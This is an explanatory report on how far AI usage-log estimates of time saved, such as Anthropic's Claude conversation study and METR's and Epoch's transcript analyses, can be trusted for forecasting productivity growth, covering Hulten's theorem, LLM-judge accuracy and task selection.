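# How reliable are usage-log estimates of AI productivity for forecasting economic transformation?

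## From minutes saved on a task to growth in the economy

Usage-log estimates of AI productivity are based on usage logs, or transcripts, which are stored records of what a person and an AI system wrote and did in a session. A language model reads each record and estimates how long the work took with AI and how long it would have taken without it. Researchers then weight the time savings by how much of the economy's work they affect, and express the total as a rate of growth. The best-known example is from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Its *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) put the potential gain to US labor productivity at 1.8 percentage points a year, which the company later cut to about 1.0. The method is appealing because logs cover almost anything people bring to the system, while experiments cover a few narrow tasks and government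 statistics are coarse.

If someone writes a report with Claude's help, for example, the AI judge might estimate that a competent professional would have needed 90 minutes alone and that the user spent 18. These figures match the averages Anthropic found across 100,000 conversations, in which tasks would have taken about 90 minutes unaided and Claude saved roughly 80 percent of that time. The 90 minutes is a counterfactual time, meaning how long the task would have taken without AI, so no log can record it.

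The user appears to have saved 72 minutes, but several conditions must hold before that saving shows up in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces. First, the report had to be worth writing. People use AI for some work they would otherwise have skipped (task substitution), and a user who writes a report only because it now takes 18 minutes presumably values it at less than 90 minutes of work. The output also had to be usable. Anthropic cannot see what people do to a draft after they leave the chat. If this user spends another 40 minutes correcting it, the job takes 58 minutes and the saving drops from 80 percent to 36 percent.

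The freed time must also be used to produce something. An employee who finishes early and then idles produces no more in a paid day than before. The logged session must also be typical of the work it represents, which is doubtful because people tend to use AI for tasks where they expect it to help, a habit called task selection. Evidence on these conditions comes from comparisons of AI judges' estimates with tracked working time, the make-up of the logs, randomized experiments, surveys, company records and national statistics.

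### Time saving, speed-up and log gain

Time saving is the share of the unassisted time that AI removes:

time saving = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

If a report takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, the time saving is 1 − 18/90, or 80 percent. The speed-up is the time without AI divided by the time with it, which is 90/18, or 5x. An 80 percent time saving is therefore the same change as a fivefold speed-up or a 400 percent rise in output per hour.

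Economists usually work with the natural logarithm of the speed-up, here ln 5 = 1.61, because successive gains can then be added instead of multiplied. A worker who becomes twice as fast, and then two and a half times as fast again, has a total log gain of ln 2 + ln 2.5 = ln 5. The log gain is close to the percentage change for small changes but very different for large ones.

Studies report their results in different units that are easy to confuse. If workers produce x percent more per hour, the log gain is ln(1 + x), with x written as a fraction. If they save x percent of their time, the log gain is −ln(1 − x), which is larger. A 50 percent rise in output per hour is equivalent to a time saving of 33 percent.

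| Time saving | Speed-up | Extra output per hour | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11x | 11% | 0.11 |
| 33% | 1.5x | 50% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 2x | 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 5x | 400% | 1.61 |
| 90% | 10x | 900% | 2.30 |
| 95% | 20x | 1,900% | 3.00 |

The log gain rises faster as the percentage of time saved grows. Going from an 80 to a 90 percent saving adds 0.69 to the log gain, as much as going from no saving to 50 percent. For the 90-minute report, going from 80 to 90 percent cuts the time with AI from 18 minutes to 9. When savings are large, a small error in the time with AI therefore changes the log gain a great deal.

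### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by a combined measure of inputs, chiefly labor and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares two firms that each dig a mile of trench a day. One employs ten people with shovels. The other employs two people and uses an excavator that costs as much as eight more workers. The second firm has five times the labor productivity but the same TFP. Similarly, a company that installed AI hardware costing as much as the wages it saved would raise its labor productivity but not its TFP.

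Labor productivity growth is roughly total factor productivity (TFP) growth plus contributions from changes in capital per hour worked and in workers' skills and experience. If capital grows in step with output, labor productivity growth equals TFP growth divided by labor's share of income. Anthropic used a share of 0.64, so 1 percentage point of TFP growth goes with about 1.6 points of labor productivity growth. Two forecasts can therefore look far apart just because one is for TFP and the other is for labor productivity.

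The official definitions also determine which time savings show up in productivity statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook includes coffee breaks and machine downtime in hours worked, so time saved on a task and then spent idle at the office still counts. The bureau excludes government, households and nonprofits serving households from its business-sector figures because statisticians estimate their output mainly from pay, a method that tends to show little or no productivity growth. A public-school teacher who plans lessons in a fifth of the time therefore won't affect those figures. Anthropic's calculation nevertheless attributes about 3 percent of the national gain to secondary school teachers.

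### Jobs as bundles of tasks

AI rarely speeds up a whole job evenly. It may help a home inspector write reports faster, but the inspector still has to drive to the house and inspect it, and those tasks then take up a larger share of the day. Economists therefore describe a job as a bundle of tasks and ask how a technology affects each one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, trace this approach to work by Joseph Zeira in 1998 and later by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In these models, automation means shifting a task from labor to capital while people keep doing the others.

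Researchers take the list of tasks from O*NET, a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It covers 923 occupations and contains more than 19,000 task statements, each a short description of something a worker does. The department updates it with surveys of workers, supplemented in some cases by occupation experts.

The surveys rate tasks for importance, relevance and frequency, according to O*NET's *What's New?* page. A growth calculation needs the hours workers spend on each task, and Anthropic had Claude estimate those too. For example, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code. A task's weight is its share of the occupation's time multiplied by the occupation's share of all US wages. Anthropic notes that formal task descriptions omit tacit knowledge, relationships and judgment under uncertainty, and that the connections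 between tasks may matter as much as the time saved on any one of them.

### Hulten's theorem

The step from weighted tasks to the whole economy rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it as

d log TFP = Σ λᵢ × d log Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, λᵢ is that producer's sales divided by GDP, and d log means a small change in the logarithm. If an activity with a weight of 5 percent becomes 1 percent more productive, TFP rises by 0.05 percent. The reason is simple enough. A producer who becomes slightly more efficient releases inputs for use elsewhere, and at current prices those inputs are worth the efficiency gain times the producer's sales. When the improvement makes only labor more effective, the right weight is the producer's wage bill as a share of GDP,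 which is why estimates built on time savings use wages.

Suppose an economy has two tasks, and people spend 10 of every 100 hours writing reports and 90 on everything else. All hours earn the same wage, and labor is the only input. If AI raises output per hour on reports by 10 percent, the formula gives 0.10 × ln 1.1 = 0.0095, a gain of just under 1 percent. If AI makes report-writing five times as fast, the formula gives 0.10 × ln 5 = 0.161, or 17.5 percent more output. Spread over ten years, that is 1.6 percent a year, after which the growth stops.

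The second answer is easy to check by counting hours. Suppose the economy needs reports in fixed proportion to everything else. The old output now takes 2 + 90 = 92 hours instead of 100, so output per hour has risen by 8.7 percent, half of what the formula gave. The formula keeps the weight on reports at 10 percent throughout. That weight is right for the first few minutes saved, but as reports take less time, they make up a smaller share of working time, and each further speed-up raises output per hour by less.

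It is exact for large changes only if people respond to cheaper reports by ordering so many more that report-writing still fills 10 hours in every 100. Economists call this the Cobb–Douglas case. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, is then exactly one. Here is how total output per hour changes in the two-task economy under different elasticities:

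| Elasticity of substitution | Reports 1.1x as fast | Reports 5x as fast | Reports instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0.92% | 8.7% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.94% | 12% | 23% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0.96% | 17.5% | no limit |

The choice makes little difference for a small improvement, but it doubles the calculated gain for a fivefold one, and fivefold speed-ups are typical of the AI judge's estimates. If the elasticity were above one, the formula would understate the gain instead of overstating it.

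Which row is closest to the truth is an empirical question. Baqaee and Farhi cite studies that find elasticities well below one, and sometimes near zero, between the inputs that industries use, although rival firms within an industry can easily replace one another. They illustrate the point with Walmart and electricity production, which each have sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP. The theorem implies that a large failure in either would do equal damage, which few people would believe. The effect adds up over long periods. They calculate that the growing weight of slow-improving sectors reduced cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

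Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the scarcest task limits it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

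### Why experiments randomize

Applying Hulten's theorem to time savings produces an estimate of economic growth even if AI did not cause the savings. Suppose a programmer has five easy jobs that take one hour each and five hard jobs that take four hours each, with or without AI. If she uses AI only for the easy jobs, her AI-assisted jobs average one hour and the others average four. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that AI cuts the time per job by 75 percent.

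Any such comparison combines the effect of AI with whatever difference would have existed without it. A randomized experiment removes that other difference by assigning AI to people or jobs at random. If the programmer tosses a coin to decide whether to use AI on each job, hard and easy jobs tend to be split evenly between the two groups, both averages tend toward two and a half hours, and the false saving disappears. Randomization also balances factors nobody thought to measure, such as skill or motivation. Chance can still make the groups uneven in a small experiment, but researchers can calculate how large a difference chance alone would plausibly produce.

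Usage logs contain no comparison group, so the AI judge has to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. Even perfect estimates would cover only the tasks that people chose to bring to the AI. Experiments have typically found savings well below 80 percent, though each result applies only to the people, tasks and AI models tested.

### What counts as economic transformation

Forecasters use "transformation" to mean much faster growth than in a good decade. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also examines a roughly tenfold acceleration, which it compares to the Industrial Revolution. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A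 Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets a lower threshold of TFP growth at least three to five times its historical average.

Historical growth, by contrast, has been very steady. Jones notes that US growth has run at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Labor productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year since 1947 and by 1.8 percent since 2019. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists and AI experts, reports that TFP growth rose by 0.6 percentage points during the information-technology boom of the late 1990s. US GDP has not grown faster than 3.5 percent a year over any ten-year period since 1992–2001. Several economists in the survey pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

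An extra percentage point of growth a year would therefore resemble the late 1990s. It would matter a good deal, because output doubles in 35 years at 2 percent growth and in a little over 23 at 3 percent. But ten years of 20 percent growth would bring about 90 years of progress at the usual pace, according to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate on explosive growth. Anthropic's original estimate works out at about 1.1 points of TFP growth, which would roughly double the recent rate but still fall short of the lowest of the three bars.

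The explosive-growth scenarios also rest on a different mechanism from Anthropic's estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu derive theirs from a rapidly expanding AI workforce that brings increasing returns to scale, so that growth leads to faster growth. Anthropic's estimate counts only faster completion of existing tasks. It leaves out faster scientific research and the reorganization of firms, although Anthropic itself says the transformative gains from electrification and computing came from reorganizing production.

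## How AI models estimate time saved from usage logs, and how accurate they are

A chat log shows only part of the time a user spent on a task, and it doesn't show how long the task would have taken without AI. In its November 2025 study, Anthropic had Claude estimate both times.

### How Anthropic built its task-level estimate

The 100,000 conversations came from free, Pro and Max users of Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Claude read each anonymized transcript and, in response to two separate prompts, estimated how many hours "a competent professional" would need to complete the tasks Claude had done and how many minutes the user had spent. The first estimate assumed that the professional had the necessary skills, background information and tools. For the second, Claude was instructed to consider the number and complexity of the messages, realistic typing and reading speeds, and the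 time people need to think of questions and review answers. Claude wrote a few sentences of reasoning before giving each number, which Anthropic later found improved the time estimates substantially.

The judge uses a professional's time as the baseline, so its estimate for a lease drafted with Claude would be the same whether the user would otherwise have spent a weekend on it, paid a lawyer or gone without a lease. Anthropic notes that this could understate the gain, because hiring and briefing a professional takes effort, or overstate it, if Claude's work is worse than the professional's.

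Claude then matched the conversations to O*NET tasks, and Anthropic took the median time for each task. The median limits the effect of a few extreme estimates, but it can also obscure long requests that account for most of the hours. If nine people ask for a ten-minute fix and one asks for a ten-hour rewrite, the median is ten minutes even though the rewrite accounts for most of the work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time AI saves, gives a constructed example in which the typical task takes about 10 percent longer with a tool while total hours fall by about 10 percent, because the tool helps most with long tasks.

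### What the judge estimated

On Claude's estimates, the average task, at 1.4 hours of unaided work, would have cost $55 in wages. The median conversation had a time saving of 84 percent, and the median O*NET task one of 81 percent. Most tasks fell between 50 and 95 percent. These are some of Anthropic's examples, with the speed-up that each saving implies:

| Type of work | Estimated time saving | Speed-up |
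|---|---|---|
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% | 1.25x |
| Hardware issues | 56% | 2.3x |
| Interpreting financial data | 80% | 5x |
| Writing invoices, memos and similar documents | 87% | 7.7x |
| Healthcare assistance | 90% | 10x |
| Compiling information from reports | 95% | 20x |
| Developing a curriculum (4.5 hours cut to 11 minutes) | 96% | 25x |

The ordering is plausible. Anthropic suggests that Claude saves little time on diagnostic images because experts already check them quickly, but that it can extract information from reports far faster than a person. Estimated task lengths also vary sensibly, from about two hours for management tasks to 0.3–0.5 hours for food preparation, installation and transportation.

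Anthropic used slightly modified versions of the same prompts for a January 2026 report on about a million conversations. The estimates averaged 3.1 hours without AI, more than double the earlier figure, and 15.4 minutes with it. People may have brought longer tasks, but the modified prompts or a different way of averaging could also have contributed to the increase. Anthropic had tested its new measures mainly for "directional accuracy" and warned against treating any of them as exact.

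### Testing the unaided time

Anthropic first checked whether the judge's estimates depended on the wording of the prompt. It ran several versions on 1,800 conversations each. One version referred to an "employee with appropriate skills" and another to a worker "competent in the relevant field". The logarithms of the estimated times had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern.

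These correlations show that the judge is consistent, but not that it is accurate. Every version went to the same model, so any systematic error in that model would affect all the answers.

Comparing the judge's estimates with recorded working times is more informative. Anthropic did this using 1,000 tickets, which are short descriptions of bugs or feature requests, from open-source software projects. For each ticket, the developers had recorded how long they expected the work to take and how long it took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received only the title and description.

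| Estimator | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation on log times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude came close to the developers on rank correlation, which measures only whether an estimator puts the tickets in the right order. Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. The gap is larger for the correlation on log times, which also depends on how far apart the tickets are. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in log times that a straight-line fit to the estimates can explain, which is about 45 percent for the developers and 21 percent for Claude. Still, Claude did fairly well given that it had never seen the code, while the developers knew it thoroughly and had done similar jobs before.

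Claude also overestimated the time for short tickets and underestimated it for long ones. Estimators with little information tend to do this, since the safest guess about an unfamiliar job is near the average. The two errors can offset each other in an overall average, but they stop offsetting when the mix of tasks changes, and a set of chat conversations may contain many more short jobs than a set of software tickets. Overall, Claude tended to overestimate, so Anthropic concluded that actual task lengths may be slightly shorter than it reported.

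The ticket test differs from the main study in two ways. The judge had less information than a full transcript would give it, which probably lowered its measured accuracy. All the tickets also concerned software, so the test doesn't show whether Claude can estimate how long a teacher needs to plan a lesson or a lawyer needs to write a memo.

Newer models show similar errors. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how long human experts would need for tasks in two benchmarks, and included reference tasks in the prompt for calibration. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles from competitions, both models ranked the tasks by difficulty roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. Part of that gap may arise because the recorded time is that of the first solver, who is faster than a typical expert. On SWE-bench Verified, a set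 of real software issues that human annotators had sorted by likely duration, both models' estimates fell within a narrow range and barely separated the longer tasks from one another.

Liu and colleagues got better results by inferring each task's difficulty from which AI models could solve it, instead of asking a judge for a time. They then converted difficulty into human time using 170 tasks with known durations. On Cybench, 92 percent of the resulting estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded time. The method requires tasks that many models have attempted and that someone can mark as passed or failed. Chat logs don't meet either requirement, so researchers who work with them still have to ask a judge. Work outside economics has the same problem. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of the length of machine-learning tasks that AI can complete, uses only model-estimated human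 times and has no measured times to check them against.

Models are poor at predicting how long they will take to complete a task themselves. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated their own running time four- to sevenfold across 68 tasks, predicting minutes for jobs that they finished in seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested newer agents on longer work and also found that most forecasts were too high. These results are weaker evidence about how well models estimate human time from usage logs, because a model could misjudge its own speed and still estimate people's times accurately. In fact, Garikaparthi attributes the errors to models having learned about durations from text without any experience of their own speed.

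### Why the right order is not enough

If a judge doubled every unaided time, a 20-minute job would become 40 minutes and a three-hour job would become six hours. The order of the jobs and the ratios between them would not change, so both correlations would be the same as if the judge had made no error. A validation test that reports only correlations therefore cannot detect this kind of mistake.

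The time saving, however, depends directly on the level. Take the typical case in which the judge puts the unaided time at 90 minutes and the user spent 18:

| True unaided time | Judge's overestimate | True time saving | True speed-up | True log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | none | 80% | 5x | 1.61 |
| 60 minutes | 1.5x | 70% | 3.3x | 1.20 |
| 45 minutes | 2x | 60% | 2.5x | 0.92 |
| 30 minutes | 3x | 40% | 1.7x | 0.51 |

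A growth estimate is a weighted sum of these log gains, so any error in them carries into the total. If every task had an estimated saving of 80 percent and the judge's unaided times were all twice the true ones, the correct growth figure would be 43 percent lower than the estimate. If the true unaided time were instead 180 minutes, the log gain would be 2.30, and the published figure would be too low.

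A constant error matters much less when researchers are only comparing tasks or tracking one measure over time, because it adds the same amount to every log gain and cancels out in the difference. Anthropic recommends its estimates for these purposes, and the ticket test gives some support for this. But comparisons over time work only if the judge stays the same. If researchers replace it with a newer model, as they naturally will, they could mistake a change in the judge for a change in productivity.

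### The time spent with AI is also a guess

Both of Anthropic's validation tests check estimates of how long tasks would take without AI. The time a user spends with AI seems easier to estimate because the judge can read the conversation, but the text does not show how long the user paused between messages or what they did afterwards. The prompt lets the judge include time spent running code or carrying out suggestions elsewhere if it is directly relevant to the task, but the judge has to guess how much there was. In Anthropic's curriculum example, half an hour spent adapting the material to the class would cut the speed-up from 25x to 6.6x.

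AI agents are poor at judging from text alone how long even their own work took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their finished runs had taken, then repeated the question after removing timestamps and other time cues from the record. The typical error nearly doubled for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and it grew 2.5-fold for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and fivefold for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the increase came from short questions on which the agents had stretched out their work to fill a requested time. A person who leaves a chat open over lunch may create a similar gap between the text and the elapsed time.

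Lijo uses data from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, to show how much time checking can take. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a finished piece of work. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed each one would save at most 72 percent of the time, a 3.6x speed-up. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39 percent of the time. If the expert has to redo the rest from scratch, the saving falls to 11 percent.

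In GDPval, reviewing took 27 percent as long as doing the task. At that rate, reviewing Anthropic's average 90-minute task would take 24 minutes, longer than the 18 minutes that the judge's figures imply for the entire task with AI. The comparison is rough, because GDPval's tasks take most of a working day and a short chat answer may need proportionally less checking. Even so, an 80 percent time saving is hard to reconcile with thorough review of these tasks.

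Many users presumably don't review AI output thoroughly, which makes them look more productive in the logs. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other only reads it through and finishes in six. A method that counts only minutes shows a larger saving for the second analyst, even though someone will have to deal with the wrong figures later. By Lijo's arithmetic, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if the average error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

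### METR's study of its own engineers

Logs from coding agents carry timestamps, so researchers can at least measure when a user was active. Amy Deng used these timestamps in a February 2026 study for METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR had found experiments on AI's productivity effects increasingly expensive, because developers lose more and more by working without AI, and Deng wanted to know whether transcripts could be a cheaper substitute. She collected 5,305 transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

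Deng divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. She counted each window only once, even if the person was active in several sessions. This method can overcount, because one quick message adds ten minutes, and undercount, because half an hour spent testing code without typing adds nothing. METR had said in a January 2026 note that measuring the time people spend prompting, waiting and checking would take much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from the code editor Cursor.

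To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, Deng first had GPT-4o condense the agent's side of each transcript while leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output. Deng told GPT-5 not to count work that the user had rejected or abandoned, time spent setting up agents, or fixes for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. Anthropic's prompt doesn't include these exclusions.

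Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of them for their own transcripts, and one estimated the other eight from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions alone. The judge was typically within a factor of two to three of the human figure, with some larger misses, and the correlation on log times was 0.83. That is much higher than the 0.46 in Anthropic's ticket test, but the two correlations measure different things. Deng's human figures are guesses about work that nobody did by hand, and a transcript with finished code shows far more about a job than a ticket's title. In a further check on one person's work, the lines of code committed each day explained about 46 percent of the variation in the judge's daily totals.

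Dividing the judge's unaided time by the measured time gave each person a speed-up:

| Staff member | Estimated speed-up | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Main agents running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 11.3 | 2.32 |
| B | 6.3x | 4.1 | 1.52 |
| C | 5.1x | 3.9 | 1.40 |
| D | 3.9x | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| E | 3.3x | 3.0 | 1.19 |
| F | 3.2x | 3.2 | 1.26 |
| G | 2.1x | 1.3 | 1.05 |

Deng put the range at about 1.5x to 13x, allowing for day-to-day variation. That range doesn't include the judge's error, which could shift everyone's figure in the same direction. For staff member A, multiplying the speed-up by the hours implies roughly 130 hours of unaided engineering on an average active day, or more than three 40-hour weeks. If the judge's estimate were two to three times too high, the figure would still be 44 to 66 hours.

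Deng believes that the judge overestimated the times, since it gave longer times than the humans for most of the 34 transcripts. She also asked several staff members, at the end of a working day or the next morning, how many times faster they had completed their Claude Code work than they could have without it. Every answer was below the speed-up calculated from the transcripts, and most were below the lower end of its 90 percent confidence interval. But people also estimate their own speed-up poorly. Lijo notes that developers in METR's earlier experiment were off by about 40 percentage points. The survey therefore doesn't establish which method is closer to the truth.

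There are better reasons to doubt the judge's estimates. It tends to count a task as successful if the user leaves without complaining. It reads one transcript at a time, so it can count the same work twice when a user retries a failed task in a new session. It also estimates how long a generic experienced engineer would take, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialize in and would have finished sooner. Agents also often break a job into small steps that a person would have skipped.

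### Why Deng calls the speed-up a soft upper bound

Even a perfect judge would measure how long it takes to reproduce what people made with AI, not how much additional valuable work they got done. The clearest difference comes from task substitution. Of the eight code changes that one staff member labeled, 3.5 would not have been made without AI, and these accounted for about 47 percent of the estimated unaided time. Anthropic's employees similarly reported in an internal survey that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Deng calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks," meaning that they are nice to have but not worth the many hours they would take by hand, yet the judge counts all of those hours.

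The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a 4x speed-up and four hours in meetings. The day's output would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall speed-up is 2.5x. Task selection also inflates the estimates, and METR argued in May 2026 that Anthropic's fivefold speed-up probably overstates the gain for this reason.

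The bound is soft because the total gain could exceed the coding figure. This could happen if the same researcher also got a very large speed-up on work outside Claude Code, such as asking a chatbot questions. Deng thinks this is unlikely for her seven colleagues.

### Agents working in parallel

Staff member A often had more than ten terminal sessions open, switched between projects, and wrote detailed plans so that agents could work alone for one to three hours or more. Across the seven people, days with more agents running at once tended to have higher speed-ups. In one session, A sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that the work would have taken 785 minutes unaided, which gave a speed-up of 196x. Deng found that such extremes did not drive A's average, since the mean and median across sessions were fairly close.

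Working on several tasks in parallel can raise output in ways that per-task time savings don't capture. Someone supervising three agents might finish three times as many tasks even if each takes as long as before. Experiments that assign developers one task at a time could miss this gain, and Deng suggests that METR's earlier experiment may have understated AI's potential for that reason. She also warns that the correlation does not establish causation. People may run several agents on days when they have work that is easy to delegate, and the extra tasks may be the ones they value least.

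Parallel work also makes it harder to define how long a task takes with AI. If someone switches between four projects in an hour, there is no obvious way to divide that hour among them. In February 2026, METR reported that its measurements of time per task had become unreliable for developers who used several agents at once, even though the experiment was designed to collect that information. Deng avoids the problem by adding up whole days. An analysis like Anthropic's, which assigns minutes to each conversation without totaling them by user, can't identify overlapping conversations.

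### Engineering effort in the Codex repository

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, adapted Deng's method to a public record of finished work. It analyzed the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose developers have unusually good access to AI tools. The data covered 7,524 merged pull requests (sets of code changes accepted into the project) from April 2025 to June 2026, and Epoch focused on 41 core contributors.

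Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how many hours one experienced engineer would need to produce each change without AI, and Epoch took the middle estimate. It then used dates in the code history to infer which days the contributor had worked on the change, spread the hours over those days, and added up each person's hours per day.

| Quarter | Working days in the data | Days with 12 or more estimated hours | Days with 24 or more estimated hours |
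|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day unaided. If the judges' estimates and the dates are accurate, a day above the 24-hour line would therefore show that AI helped, even without a record of how long the person worked. But if the estimates are too high by a factor of two, a "24-hour day" contains only 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer can manage without AI. The dates could also mislead, because someone who works on a change for three days and saves it to the code history only on the last will appear to have done everything in one day.

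The time estimates from Epoch's three judge models were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.95 to 0.98 on log times, so the models largely matched on which changes were bigger. But on the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. For a job that took 18 minutes with AI, a gap that size could put the unaided time at either 36 or 90 minutes, and the time saving at either 50 or 80 percent. Anthropic's study used judges from a single model family, so it couldn't show whether estimates from different families would differ this much.

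The trend in these estimates is more convincing than their absolute size. The same judges scored every quarter, so a constant error can't explain why the share of days estimated at more than 12 hours more than tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The increase is consistent with AI helping more, but part of it may come from agents writing longer code than a person would for the same purpose. Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

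Extra reasoning and context barely changed the judges' estimates. On 20 randomly chosen pull requests, extended reasoning moved the median estimate by about 10 percent, and adding file-reading tools and the complete code change produced a median shift of zero. The estimates therefore seem to differ in level because they rest on different assumptions about how fast an engineer works, and probably not because of hasty reading. Epoch has no measured times for these pull requests, so it can't determine which model is closest.

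## Which tasks and users appear in the logs

Even if an AI judge estimated the length of every task correctly, it would measure savings only on the work people brought to one company's products. That work differs from other work in the economy in four ways, and most of these differences raise the estimated gain.

| What is selected | How it happens | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within a job | Workers use AI where they expect it to help | Too high for the job as a whole |
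| Extra work (task substitution) | People do things with AI that they would otherwise have skipped | Too high, because the judge credits the full unaided time |
| Users | Logs contain early adopters and people who kept using the product | Probably too high for the average worker |
| Products | Each study covers some of one company's products | Could be too high or too low |

### Choosing tasks within a job

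People who use AI heavily are choosy about what they give it, so the logs contain tasks that are unusually well suited to AI. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reports that they tended to hand over work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring, and kept high-level design and decisions that required knowledge of the organization. One person said they probably wouldn't use Claude for a task that would take less than ten minutes by hand, and another did the work by hand when Claude lacked too much of the background. Employees also avoided using Claude in situations that METR's earlier experiment had linked to slower work with AI, such as large and complex codebases.

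Scientists also use Claude more for tasks that AI could in theory do well. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7 percent of the Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of the Claude Code sessions, but only an estimated 27.6 percent of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). For the study, a language model scored how well AI could in theory do each research task. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the top-scoring fifth of tasks made up two to four times as large a share of Claude use as of research time, while scientists hardly used Claude for the bottom fifth, which included most physical work.

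A growth estimate can assume no gain for physical work. Selection within an O*NET task is harder to correct, because Anthropic's calculation applies the median saving from the matching conversations to all the time workers spend on that task. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours a week drafting contracts. She uses Claude for four hours' worth of routine drafting, which cuts that time by 80 percent, and does the other six hours by hand. Her drafting now takes 6.8 hours, a saving of 32 percent. Applying the 80 percent to all ten hours would give a log gain of 1.61 instead of 0.39. The six hours by hand are not in the logs, so researchers would need other data on the lawyer's week to notice the error.

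Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab was one of three outside research groups that Anthropic let study its usage data in spring 2026. It found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. But a consequential task can still be easy for AI, as with a routine letter to a landlord, so we can't tell from this finding how much larger the savings are on logged work than on other work.

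### Work that people would otherwise have skipped

By an estimate from the same survey, Anthropic's employees would have skipped 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Anthropic's examples include nice-to-have dashboards, documentation, extra testing, and exploratory work that would have cost too much to do by hand. In the company's Claude Code logs, 8.6 percent of tasks were "papercut fixes", repairs to small annoyances that teams usually put off.

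The figure is imprecise because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people what share of the work nobody would have done if Claude hadn't, and offered five answer bands, each 20 percentage points wide. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, the true average of people's estimates could be from 17 to 37 percent. The respondents were Anthropic employees who answered under their own names, and about half had replied to an open invitation. In METR's transcript study, work that would otherwise have gone undone made up 47 percent of the estimated unaided time, but that figure comes from eight code changes by one person.

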